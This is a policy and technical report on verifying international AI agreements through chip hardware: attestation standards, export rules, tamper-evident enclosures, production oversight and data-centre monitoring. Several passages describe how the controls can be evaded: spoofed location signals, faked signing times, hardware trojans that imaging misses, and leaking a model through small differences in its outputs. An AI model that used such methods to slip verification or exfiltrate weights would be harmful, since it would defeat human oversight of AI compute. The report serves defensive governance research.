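Huizenga's text would let Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties. That makes sense for preventing smuggling, because the risk of diversion varies between countries. But if the hardware also differed, chips sold in the United States might lack features a treaty required, and the lock-in calculation would apply to them as well.

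Petrie and colleagues imagine verification systems starting in foreign data centres under export rules, then spreading to the leading AI companies' own facilities once governments want assurance about each other. Using the same hardware in both places would make that expansion much faster, but domestic owners could reasonably fear that reporting would become compulsory. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly implemented mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance. A drafter who wants the hardware installed at home could require new legislation before anyone turns on reporting there.

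### Secret or published design

On reversibility alone, secrecy is the better starting point, because a government can publish a secret design later but cannot undo its publication.

A design that nobody expected to publish may be unfit for publication. Its security may depend on attackers not knowing how it works, or it may contain components whose owners forbid disclosure. A sensible rule would keep operating details such as inspection dates and alarm thresholds confidential, but require the mechanism to stay secure against an attacker who knows its design. The government could also require chipmakers to obtain the right to disclose the design later.

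This requires outside testing, which takes time and may embarrass the companies. CNAS recommends official programmes to attack the mechanisms and a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the lack of such testing by leading experts among the industry's main security failings, so even a government with no interest in a treaty would benefit from requiring it.

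Chipmakers should also record why they made each design decision. Before states rely on an existing system, Petrie and colleagues would have experts from the other side review each decision and investigate any that looked suspicious. Engineers can easily write down their reasons while they work, but may struggle to reconstruct them five years later.

### A vendor, government or third-party verifier

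Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could carry out checks. No accreditation system exists yet.

The vendor could start soonest, since NVIDIA already runs such a service. But it has a commercial interest in its customers passing, and its competitors may not want to depend on it. A government verifier avoids that conflict, but foreign customers would have to send data directly to American officials. It would also need staff that BIS lacks. Avellar and Grunewald note that even the $450 million the administration requested for the bureau in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. Independent auditors would take longer to set up, and someone would have to ensure they were not lenient with the companies paying them.

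How easily a second verifier can be added matters more than who the first one is. If the rule requires chips to report in a published format and lets them respond to any server on a list that the regulator can change, a joint body could later take over verification through a firmware update. If only the vendor's server can read the reports, every new verifier will need the vendor's cooperation.

Huizenga's text allows company attestations from American firms, their subsidiaries and any other entity that Commerce finds reliable. In principle, that could include an international organisation, though a condition in the same clause assumes that an American company controls the chips.

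### A performance standard or a named method

A rule can require a specific method, such as pinging every chip daily from landmark servers, or a specific result. For example, a performance standard might require a 95% chance of discovering within 30 days that a chip had entered a forbidden country, even if the owner spent $1 million on deception.

If a rule names a method, companies can start on it at once, and inspectors can easily see whether they are using it. A performance standard needs tests, and lawyers will argue over the results. But a rule that names a method may exclude equipment that works differently. CSIS observes that some data centres deliberately have no internet connection, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to reply proves little. A foreign chipmaker might also be able to achieve the same result with a different design.

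Drafters usually compromise by requiring a result and naming one method that automatically counts as compliance. The American drafts have moved partway towards this. A July 2025 redraft published by the House Rules Committee introduced its examples of acceptable mechanisms with "such as, but not limited to". Huizenga's 2026 version accepts any method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold that another government could test against for itself.

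Commerce could set the number by regulation and revise it later, so this choice is relatively easy to reverse. Huizenga's text could slow the process because it ties the first requirement to techniques feasible on the date of enactment, which may leave newer methods to the later reviews.

### Sharing results abroad and setting review dates

A joint regime would need Commerce to share verification results with a foreign government or a joint body. Giving Commerce this power in the law costs almost nothing, but companies will resist it because the data would reveal where their customers are. A narrow clause could limit sharing to pass or fail results and require the other side to provide the same in return.

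Huizenga's text contains no such power, and it applies the confidentiality clause of existing export law to the data. Other laws may allow some sharing for enforcement. A treaty would probably need clearer authority, which Congress can take a long time to grant. The Chip Security Act took about 19 months to get from introduction to the defence package. Foreign laws may also limit the data that can be sent to the United States. The text calls for Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with such restrictions.

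Review dates make the other choices reversible in practice. But they create uncertainty for chipmakers, who may hesitate to invest in a standard that could change.

The rule's dates need to fit the chip design cycle. Huizenga's text would allow the first assessment to be as late as December 2028. If a hardware change takes two to three years, an assessment then would affect chips that reach the market in about 2031. A better rule would require a review of anything set permanently at the factory, particularly the keys, before chipmakers complete their next designs. It could leave thresholds, methods and verifiers to the regular reviews.

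A useful review would also examine whether another state could rely on the system. The assessments in Huizenga's text cover tampering, cost, smuggling and American technological leadership, but not reliance by other states.

### A checklist for judging a draft rule

The table starts with the questions where a bad answer is hardest to repair, so a draft that does badly on the first three is more worrying than one that does badly on the rest. The last column applies the questions to Huizenga's version of June 2026, which may differ from the final law.

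| Question | Answer that keeps a mutual regime possible | Repairing a bad answer | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone replace the keys that control firmware? | Yes, through a protected procedure and spare key slots | New chips, over several years | Does not mention keys |
| Can one party disable chips remotely? | No, including by withholding licences or updates | Firmware can remove the function, but buyers may not believe it has gone | Does not direct Commerce to require it, but does not forbid it |
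| Do domestic chips have the same hardware? | Yes, even if only exports report | New chips, plus a change in the law | Does not direct Commerce to cover chips in the United States |
| Could the chipmaker publish the design safely? | Yes, with outside testing and a right to disclose | Possible, unless security depends on secrecy | Does not address publication |
| Can a new verifier take over? | Yes, through a published format and a changeable list | Firmware, with the vendor's help | Commerce may approve other entities |
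| Does the rule set a result that others can test? | Yes, with numbers and at least one approved method | A new regulation | Sets a result and an open list of methods, without numbers |
| May the government share results abroad? | Yes, within narrow limits and on equal terms | New legislation, perhaps over a year or more | Contains no such power |
| Do reviews come before the next chip designs are final? | Yes, and they consider whether other states could join | A new regulation or law | Within two years, then yearly for three years |

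## Writing one technical specification for several chipmakers

If NVIDIA published its report format, others could check its chips. An agreement between states would also have to cover chips from AMD, Google and Huawei. One verifier would need to judge reports from all four companies, which requires a common technical specification.

Some services already check equipment from more than one maker. Intel runs one for servers that combine its own processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The service checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and attaches NVIDIA's signed answer to the result. Rival states could not accept this arrangement under a treaty, because it would rely on a chipmaker such as Huawei to check its own chips.

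Birkholz and colleagues write that evidence often differs between vendors, but that a verifier can translate it into results with a common form. Each state could therefore run its own verifier, with a module for every chip model, if the chipmakers disclosed what their evidence meant and which values were acceptable. A single evidence format would be better, because the parties would have less code to inspect.

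### What the makers must agree on

| Element | The same for every maker | May stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | One permanent, unique number per chip, tied to a key inside it | Customer and order records |
| Message format | Field names, encodings and signature algorithms | Messages that play no part in verification |
| Measured firmware | A list of all firmware that could alter a report, with a fingerprint for each version | Source code that cannot affect a report |
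| Timing | The longest time a chip may take to answer a challenge | How the chip achieves it |
| Update rules | Version numbers that only rise, and a deadline for installing updates | Release plans and performance improvements |
| Covered-chip metric | The formula, the test program and the unit counted | Circuit layouts |
| Conformance tests | The tests, the pass marks and the laboratory's report | The maker's internal test records |

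Much of the work on identity is already done. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, 2025) defines the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed claims about a device. Each device gets a permanent, globally unique identifier, and a separate field identifies its maker. A company can generate its maker ID at random instead of registering with a central authority, so Huawei would not have to depend on an American registry. The device identifier can refer to a whole machine or to one part of it. A treaty specification would have to assign it to the chip, since technicians move parts between servers.

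Timing needs more new work. A ping's measured time includes the time the chip spends signing its reply, and chips from different makers may sign at different speeds. In optical fibre, each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. A verifier could subtract a published signing time for each model, but an owner who got the chip to sign a millisecond faster than that could make it look 100 km closer than it was. It would be safer to subtract nothing and set one signing-time limit for all makers. A limit of half a millisecond, for example, would add at most 50 km, though engineers would need to test whether small security processors can sign that quickly.

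Each firmware update changes the firmware's fingerprint, and a verifier that has not received the matching reference value will reject legitimate chips. Makers should therefore send the new values to every party before releasing an update. Who may sign the update depends on how the parties share the keys.

The parties also need a metric for deciding which chips to cover. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat the American export classification as a proof of concept. After officials revised it in October 2023, they argue, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the definition caught the right chips. Its main measure was:

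total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, far above the main threshold of 4,800. If the same chip can perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, it still scores 16,000, so the maker can't lower the score by quoting the 8-bit speed instead.

The parties would still have to decide whether to apply the formula to each piece of silicon or the whole package, and whether to trust the advertised speed or measure it. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data centre chips. They also expect the parties to keep renegotiating the thresholds. No technical measure stops a country with its own chip factories from making powerful chips without the agreed features.

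### What chipmakers may keep private

A chipmaker can keep part of a chip private if that part cannot change what the chip reports. The circuits that do the AI arithmetic are the most valuable secret, and they mostly meet this test. Firmware is harder to keep private, because other states can't tell from a matching fingerprint what the code does.

The line is easier to draw if the security functions sit in their own part of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests dedicated blocks whose design the maker could publish for outside audits. Spreading the functions throughout the chip might make them harder to disable, but it would also make them harder to audit and to move to another maker's product. Commercial designs often have this problem because their makers tie the security features closely to other proprietary systems.

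Chipmakers can redesign the parts of a chip they keep private without changing the shared interface. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, checking a single Blackwell chip takes the same software and steps as checking one from the previous generation, Hopper.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra is one of two open-source projects that offer a root of trust any chipmaker could use. It is a block of circuitry and firmware built into data centre processors, including GPUs. It began at the Open Compute Project, where companies share data centre designs. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts the code. When the processor starts, Caliptra records measurements of the code that is loading and signs reports on them. The CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, says makers should adopt the published code unchanged, which would let experts examine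 one design instead of four.

Three of the four chipmakers that a mutual regime would need already back Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and form its technical committee, according to CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025). The committee decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark. Anyone may attend meetings, contribute code or build Caliptra into a chip. Huawei could therefore use it, but only the four founders, all American companies, would have a vote on its future.

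Support for Caliptra is easier to document than sales of products that include it. A Google engineer told Dark Reading that Google was putting Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in theirs. ABI Research, a market research firm, found that no vendor had yet announced a product line with Caliptra, but expected faster progress in 2026. In August 2026 CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed conference talks on Caliptra and related work by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The talks are good evidence of interest, but they don't show that AI chips with Caliptra are in use.

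Caliptra's threat model is also too narrow for a treaty. It excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which a state laboratory could carry out. In its simpler mode, Caliptra relies on the surrounding processor for measurements, and the specification lists false measurements as a possible attack. The parties would need a protective enclosure or physical inspections as well.

OpenTitan is a separate security chip that Google developed with open-source partners and that the non-profit lowRISC maintains. It took seven years to reach a commercial product. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks now contain the chip and that Google expected to start using it in data centres later that year. OpenTitan's engineers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night and are adapting some of its components for Caliptra.

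Anyone can buy an OpenTitan chip from a supplier or manufacture one from the published design, so two rival blocs could each make the same chip in their own factories. The chip's owner can also take control of its updates. This keeps a company from depending on its supplier, but it is less helpful for a treaty, because in a mutual regime the owner is the party under inspection.

### DICE, SPDM and RATS

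A root of trust also needs agreed ways to prove its identity and send its reports. Three families of standards cover most of this.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group, standardizes how a chip derives its attestation key from its secret and its firmware measurement. Caliptra and NVIDIA's BlueField-3 networking processor both use DICE. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra, the newest draft of a related DICE standard was available only to the consortium's members. A state relying on the design would need better access.

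The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates and measurements, or to challenge it to sign a random number. DMTF, a not-for-profit industry association, published version 1.4 in May 2025. NVIDIA uses version 1.1 in several networking products, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

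SPDM has lacked a standard way for a data centre operator to give a device an identity certificate in addition to the one from its maker, so operators have had to build a separate solution for each vendor. CHIPS Alliance describes a fix, which DMTF may include in SPDM 1.5. Under this fix, the device creates a new key and signs a request that ties that key to the device's original identity and current firmware. A joint body might one day use the same procedure to issue its own certificates.

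The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, developed Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) and published the architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues. That document defines a shared vocabulary but leaves the messages themselves to other standards. The token format covers some of them. Another RATS standard, CoRIM, gives makers a common way to publish reference values. It was still a draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, but NVIDIA already uses it for networking products so that others can build their own verifiers. NVIDIA's approach is much closer to what a treaty needs than Intel's arrangement for GPUs.

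### Missing pieces for location and workloads

None of these standards verifies where a chip is. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* defines the token's location field as a latitude and longitude that the device reports about itself, which may come from a satellite fix taken hours earlier. If an owner fed the device a false satellite signal, the chip would report the wrong position with a valid signature.

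The RATS architecture uses time only to check whether a report is recent enough to trust, which could mean seconds or hours. Ping-based location verification depends on measuring time to within fractions of a millisecond. A common specification would therefore have to add a timed challenge, a way to identify the server that sent the challenge, and a limit on signing time.

Claims about workloads are further from being standardized. DICE and Caliptra identify the code that a chip loaded, but that gives little information about the model the chip later trained. The token can record whether a measurement matched its reference value, failed, did not run or was missing. But according to the standard, it is impossible to standardize what devices measure across different hardware and software.

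Petrie and Aarne list what a system for checking workloads would need, including access to the data passing through the chip, an accurate clock and compatibility with several kinds of AI chip. The parties might start with something every AI chip does, such as counting arithmetic operations, and agree on how each maker's counter should work.

The first version of a specification can leave room for such claims. Under the token standard, a verifier normally ignores any field it does not recognize, so makers can add new fields without breaking old verifiers. But an old verifier would also ignore a new kind of warning, so the specification should list the fields that every verifier must understand.

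### Cryptography that rivals would both accept

The parties would also have to agree on cryptographic algorithms, and a rival would bring up past suspicions about American standards. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two of them, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

IBM designed DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, in consultation with the NSA. The published version had a short key and tables of numbers that nobody publicly explained. Critics said the key was too short and suspected that the tables hid a weakness. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM later revealed that it had already known of the method and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. The critics were right about the key, which a purpose-built machine could find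 in less than three days by 1998.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardized method for generating the random numbers that other systems use to make cryptographic keys, is a worse precedent. Its standard included two unexplained constants. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept secret information that let them predict the generator's output. The US standards agency NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked NSA documents had strengthened suspicion that this had happened.

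Both designs were public, but outsiders did not know why the designers had chosen those numbers, so publication alone would not reassure a suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie think rivals working together on a new design could avoid this problem, because every choice would need a justification that the other side accepted. Where a design needs arbitrary constants, the parties could take them from a source that neither controls, such as the digits of pi.

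There is some precedent for putting rival countries' algorithms in one standard. China's national algorithms include SM2 for signatures, SM3 for fingerprints and SM4 for encryption. DMTF added all three to SPDM in version 1.2, according to its *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025). In February 2026 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a collection of SPDM standards based on version 1.3.1. Engineers at US and Chinese companies have also written attestation documents together. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Huawei were among the five people who wrote the RATS architecture, though it is much easier to agree on a shared vocabulary than on a shared root of trust.

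The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, went through a similar change. The Trusted Computing Group's specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in 2009. That version depended on particular algorithms, while TPM 2.0, which became the ISO standard in 2015, lets makers choose from a catalogue that includes Chinese algorithms. SPDM uses the catalogue's labels, and a test for SPDM 1.4 published by the equipment maker SANBlaze lists SM2 and SM3 under their TPM names. The Trusted Computing Group is still adding algorithms. *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026) reports two that are designed to withstand quantum computers.

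These cases show that a standard can include a rival's cryptography, but they don't show that the rival's government will then trust the whole device. The Chinese regulators who questioned NVIDIA about the H20 in 2025 were worried about hidden functions, which a different signature algorithm would not rule out.

Including an algorithm in a standard does not mean chipmakers will implement it. NVIDIA (2025) lists only American-approved algorithms for SPDM on its networking devices. Caliptra's threat model assumes that any algorithm without NIST's approval provides no security, which, taken literally, would apply to China's SM algorithms.

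The parties could require two signatures on every report, one from each country's family of algorithms, and accept the report only if both were valid. A forger would then have to break both. This needs extra silicon and signing time, and it fails if both keys come from the same compromised random number generator. To guard against that, each chip could combine the outputs of two independent generators, one from each side. The combined output would be unpredictable as long as at least one generator was unpredictable and neither could react to the other's output.

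Aarne and Petrie extend the idea to the hardware. Each bloc would design and make its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They suggest the total cost of the security features might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The two sides would still need a mutually trusted enclosure to protect the part that compares the outputs.

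### Conformance tests

Two companies can follow the same standard and still produce incompatible reports. NVIDIA documents an example in its BlueField-3 processor, whose designers followed an earlier draft and put the firmware fingerprint in a field that the official DICE registry reserves for something else. A verifier built from the registry alone might misread an accurate report. Such a mistake is much harder to correct once a government has based an accusation on it.

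Conformance tests are meant to find these differences before chips go on sale. SANBlaze's test queries a device for the SPDM versions it supports. If 1.4 is among them, the test sends the device a list of algorithms to choose from; otherwise, it skips the case. A treaty would also need tests of what a chip rejects. A laboratory could try to load old firmware or replay a previous report, and it could measure signing times while the chip was hot and busy.

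Existing projects link testing to the use of a name. A company must pass an audit before saying its product uses Caliptra, according to Keysight, which sells testing services. OpenTitan's *trademark usage policy* allows a company to call its product an OpenTitan chip only if the project has approved that specific implementation. For a treaty, laboratories from both sides could run the same tests and publish any differences in their results. Even then, a pass would apply only to the samples tested, and inspectors would have to check that the chips on sale matched those samples.

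### Whether openness helps attackers

An open design gives attackers more to study. Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing the reference values or the rules for judging a report could help someone get around the defences, and they recommend keeping them confidential. The parties could share this information with each other without publishing it.

The case for publishing the design itself is stronger. NCC Group's 2023 audit of Caliptra found 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers addressed before the report came out. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC examined OpenTitan under a strong attack model, and its findings led to several hardening measures. A secret design could have had the same flaws, with fewer people looking for them. Secrecy would also do little against the most capable attackers, because the states in the agreement would need to know the design to trust it.

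More troubling, a single missed flaw could affect every maker's chips at once if they all adopt Caliptra unchanged. Separate security processors from each bloc would reduce that risk, but only if the blocs' engineers worked independently and did not copy the same code.

### Whether standards bodies are too slow

The complaint about slowness is largely fair. The IETF had a draft of the RATS architecture by March 2020 but did not publish it until January 2023. The token standard had reached draft 10 by June 2021 (Mandyam, Lundblade and colleagues, 2021), but the final version did not appear until April 2025. ISO's collection was already one version behind SPDM when it came out. No standards body has adopted the flexHEG idea, although the non-profit Atlas Computing has presented it at a session of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, according to the agency's *AI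 Standards for Global Impact*.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading AI chips would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers waited for the final text of the standard, any delay in agreeing on it would add to that time.

Chipmakers could introduce a timed location challenge before it is standardized, because SPDM allows vendor-defined messages. Early users of the new identity procedure already rely on such messages while DMTF considers the procedure for the standard. The token standard also lets each application choose its own required fields, so a first specification could mostly select from what exists. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard and develop a more trustworthy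 one later. The interim version could settle identities, formats and tests fairly quickly, but it should not permanently fix a single country's algorithms in the silicon.

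## Checking that a rival's chips match the specification

Conformance tests cover only the chips in the laboratory's sample, and they can't rule out a hidden circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular signal. A rival government would want evidence that addresses both gaps before it relied on a chip's reports. It would also want to know whether the owner later opened the device and changed it.

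### The flexHEG design

The flexHEG proposal reduces how much hardware both sides have to trust. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-protected enclosure with a second, smaller processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the chip's internal state.

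Suppose two states agree to limit the computation in a single training run. The guarantee processor beside each AI chip in the run would count that chip's operations. The processors would exchange signed and encrypted messages and together produce a signed statement that the total was below the limit. The other state would learn that the run complied without seeing the exact total or the model.

The guarantee processor can't rely on the AI chip's own counters, because the owner or maker may have altered them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could repeat some of the work instead. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with about 0.5% of the chip's computing power could recheck the work of one unit. It could also compare the reported work with the chip's power use, which is hard to falsify without physical changes.

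Ansari identifies two weaknesses in this arrangement. It depends entirely on one processor, and researchers have not yet worked out how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through that processor.

A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the device's keys when its sensors detect tampering, and it could also burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and probably needs no battery, but it only leaves signs of tampering, so an inspector has to visit to find them. Petrie and Aarne also describe a hybrid that derives the device's key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Damaging the mesh would destroy the key, but generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

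Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That seems reasonable for limits on training, since a large run takes months and inspectors could visit before it ends. Tamper evidence is less suitable for preventing model theft, because the thief would already have a copy by the time an inspector found the broken seal.

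### Three routes to trusted hardware

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rival states to gain confidence in a security design. The states could examine an existing design, create a new one together, or each build a processor and require the outputs to match. Different parts of the device suit different approaches.

Examining an existing design works best for firmware and for the guarantee processor's logic (the plan of its circuits). Experts can read both in detail and sometimes prove mathematically that they behave as specified. Such proofs are much easier for small designs. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some open-source programs that isolate a shared computer's users from each other have only tens of thousands.

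This route costs the least if a good design already exists. Commercial designs often fall short, partly because their makers rushed to release them. Open projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan are better candidates, though a suspicious state might still refuse any design it didn't help make.

The case for a new joint design is strongest for the enclosure. Physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, and experts can't prove an enclosure secure in the way they can sometimes prove a program correct. Each side would therefore want the other to justify its choices as they worked. The main drawback is delay, because chipmakers would continue to sell AI chips without the new enclosure while the two sides developed and tested it.

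Checking that outputs match suits the finished guarantee processor, where a state may trust the published logic but not the factory that made the chip. Other countries could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

If the duplication cost 5% of the chip's price, in line with Aarne and Petrie's illustration, it would add $1,500 to a $30,000 chip, or $6 billion for four million of them. Reliability may be the bigger problem. The device locks when the processors' results differ, so a fault or sabotage in either one could stop the AI chip from working. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority, but with only two blocs, whoever made the third would have the deciding vote.

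Rivals could also divide the work on the enclosure. One bloc's enclosure could go inside the other's, or each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, so that the maker has every reason to keep the owner out. Aarne and Petrie would not have blocs make each other's guarantee processors, since a bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

### Overseeing production

A factory could still depart from a design that everyone accepts. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the ways to prevent or detect this and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Aarne and Petrie propose several checks in sequence, mainly for the guarantee processor:

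1. The plant locks its equipment to the agreed design where possible. A representative of the joint body has to authorize any other design.
2. Observers from each major bloc work at the plant and monitor it by camera. The plant restricts access and checks its staff for links to intelligence agencies.
3. Someone other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor. A random draw decides which testing facility receives each one.
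4. The chips and finished devices travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
5. Inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They feed the devices unexpected inputs and try to trigger the tamper response. They also image some of the chips in detail and compare them with the design.
6. Another random draw decides which customer receives each device, so a buyer can't arrange to get a whole altered batch.

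An attacker would have to get past several of these checks, and Aarne and Petrie think that even imperfect checks would make corrupting production harder than other attacks. They propose publishing the procedures, paying outside researchers to find flaws and asking intelligence agencies to try to defeat the system.

Admitting the observers may be the hardest part politically, since Taiwan would have to let Chinese officials into a chip plant and China would have to let Americans into one. Making the guarantee processor as a separate chip might help, because an older and less sensitive factory could probably produce it. The states could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect. The user can also choose among many equivalent layouts, which makes it hard for a saboteur at the factory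 to know where to hide a change.

The imaging step involves more than taking pictures. Technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. They then have to establish three things:

- that the silicon matches the layout the maker supplied
- that the layout matches the circuit design
- that the circuit design contains no backdoor.

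*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing scans with circuit designs as an open research problem. The work could also be slow, because modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by scanning different layers from different copies of a chip in parallel, though this destroys more chips. They could also scan only the security circuits, but they could then miss changes elsewhere.

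### How many altered chips sampling would catch

Suppose an attacker slips n altered devices into production, and inspectors select each device with probability p. One altered device escapes selection with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 devices have been altered and inspectors sample one device in 1,000, the chance that they select at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels this formula as the chance that inspectors select none, but the report's 63% chance of detection is correct.

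The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. The middle column below shows the result if they recognize only a random half of them.

| Altered devices | 1 in 1,000 sampled | 1 in 1,000 sampled, half recognized | 1 in 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% | over 99.9% |

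Spreading the altered devices over several batches does not help the attacker, because only their total number matters. But inspectors have to sample more devices when the production run is larger. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered devices, they would have to sample about 3% of output, or 30,000 devices from a run of a million.

Sampling therefore works much better against secret training runs than against model theft. A secret training run would probably need thousands of chips, and an attacker who altered that many would very likely be caught. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and a sample of one in 1,000 would almost certainly miss it.

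All these figures are upper limits if the microscope can't show the alteration. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied images of four real chips and found that imaging can miss some changes, especially on chips with smaller features. Designers can reduce the problem by avoiding components that look alike. If every altered chip contains the same invisible change, a larger sample won't help, and inspectors would need a different kind of test.

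### Doubts about present AI chips

Production oversight could protect only future devices. An early agreement would have to deal with chips already in use, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is pessimistic about relying on their security features. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' hardware protections, though some products have improved.

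Some causes of security flaws would remain even if chipmakers took security more seriously. An AI chip has to run its owner's work as fast as possible, and security measures can slow it down or delay its release. Under a treaty, the inspected state might design and manufacture the chip and control the building where it runs. If the flaws could not be fixed, replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the working paper's estimate.

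Built-in features have one large advantage. They can examine the code and data directly, while every method outside the chip has to infer what the chip is doing. The working paper does not rule out that today's features are good enough, but a state that relied on them alone would be taking a considerable risk.

### Verification outside the chip

The working paper describes six layers of verification, only one of which depends on features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, and three rely on people. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others, so a flaw in the chips would not necessarily defeat the whole system.

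Network taps copy data as it travels between chips or servers. Analysts would compare a random sample of this data with the work the owner had declared. Taps between servers are easier, but they miss data that stays inside each server. They also produce so much data that a single tap, at 100 gigabytes a second, would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but chipmakers would have to redesign some of their most advanced components to make room.

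Inspectors could use analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use, to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. They could check the declarations by rerunning random parts of the declared work on a small cluster of trusted machines. The inspecting state would supply and operate those machines, and the inspected state would control what information left the building.

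The weakness of this accounting is its margin of error. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the estimate could be off by 5%, the owner could hide 360,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That might be acceptable under a limit on the largest training runs, but it would become less acceptable as developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

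The three layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They need little new technology and help protect the other layers. A hardware specialist told the RAND researchers that changing an existing chip design normally requires several people's approval and leaves records, so many employees would know about it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff. But AI now does more of this kind of work, so there may be fewer people to interview. A government could also limit a secret project to a small, closely watched team.

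*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre that does not require a processor that both sides trust. All traffic entering or leaving the data centre would pass through a gateway containing components from each side. The gateway would compute a short digital fingerprint of the data and send only the fingerprint to the inspecting state. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, would let each side check what the other's components were doing.

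The inspecting state could later choose some fingerprints and require the owner to produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. As with altered chips, if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. This again assumes that the checkers recognize a false record when they see it.

The gateway would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the work itself. It also has a serious gap, because AI models can give slightly different answers to the same request and an owner could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making the answers exactly repeatable would largely close this gap. Inspectors would still have to make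 sure that no other connection left the building.

### Prototypes by late 2026

Developers had built or tested several parts of these systems by late 2026, but no complete flexHEG device was publicly known to have passed tests by rival states. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering in the research literature as of April.

Processors were the most advanced part. The German research organization Fraunhofer has developed a security chip from publicly available designs and manufactured it in Dresden, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant*. The chip is based on OpenTitan, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *RISC-V Secure Element*. It shows that a bloc can make its own trusted hardware from an open design, although it is not a guarantee processor.

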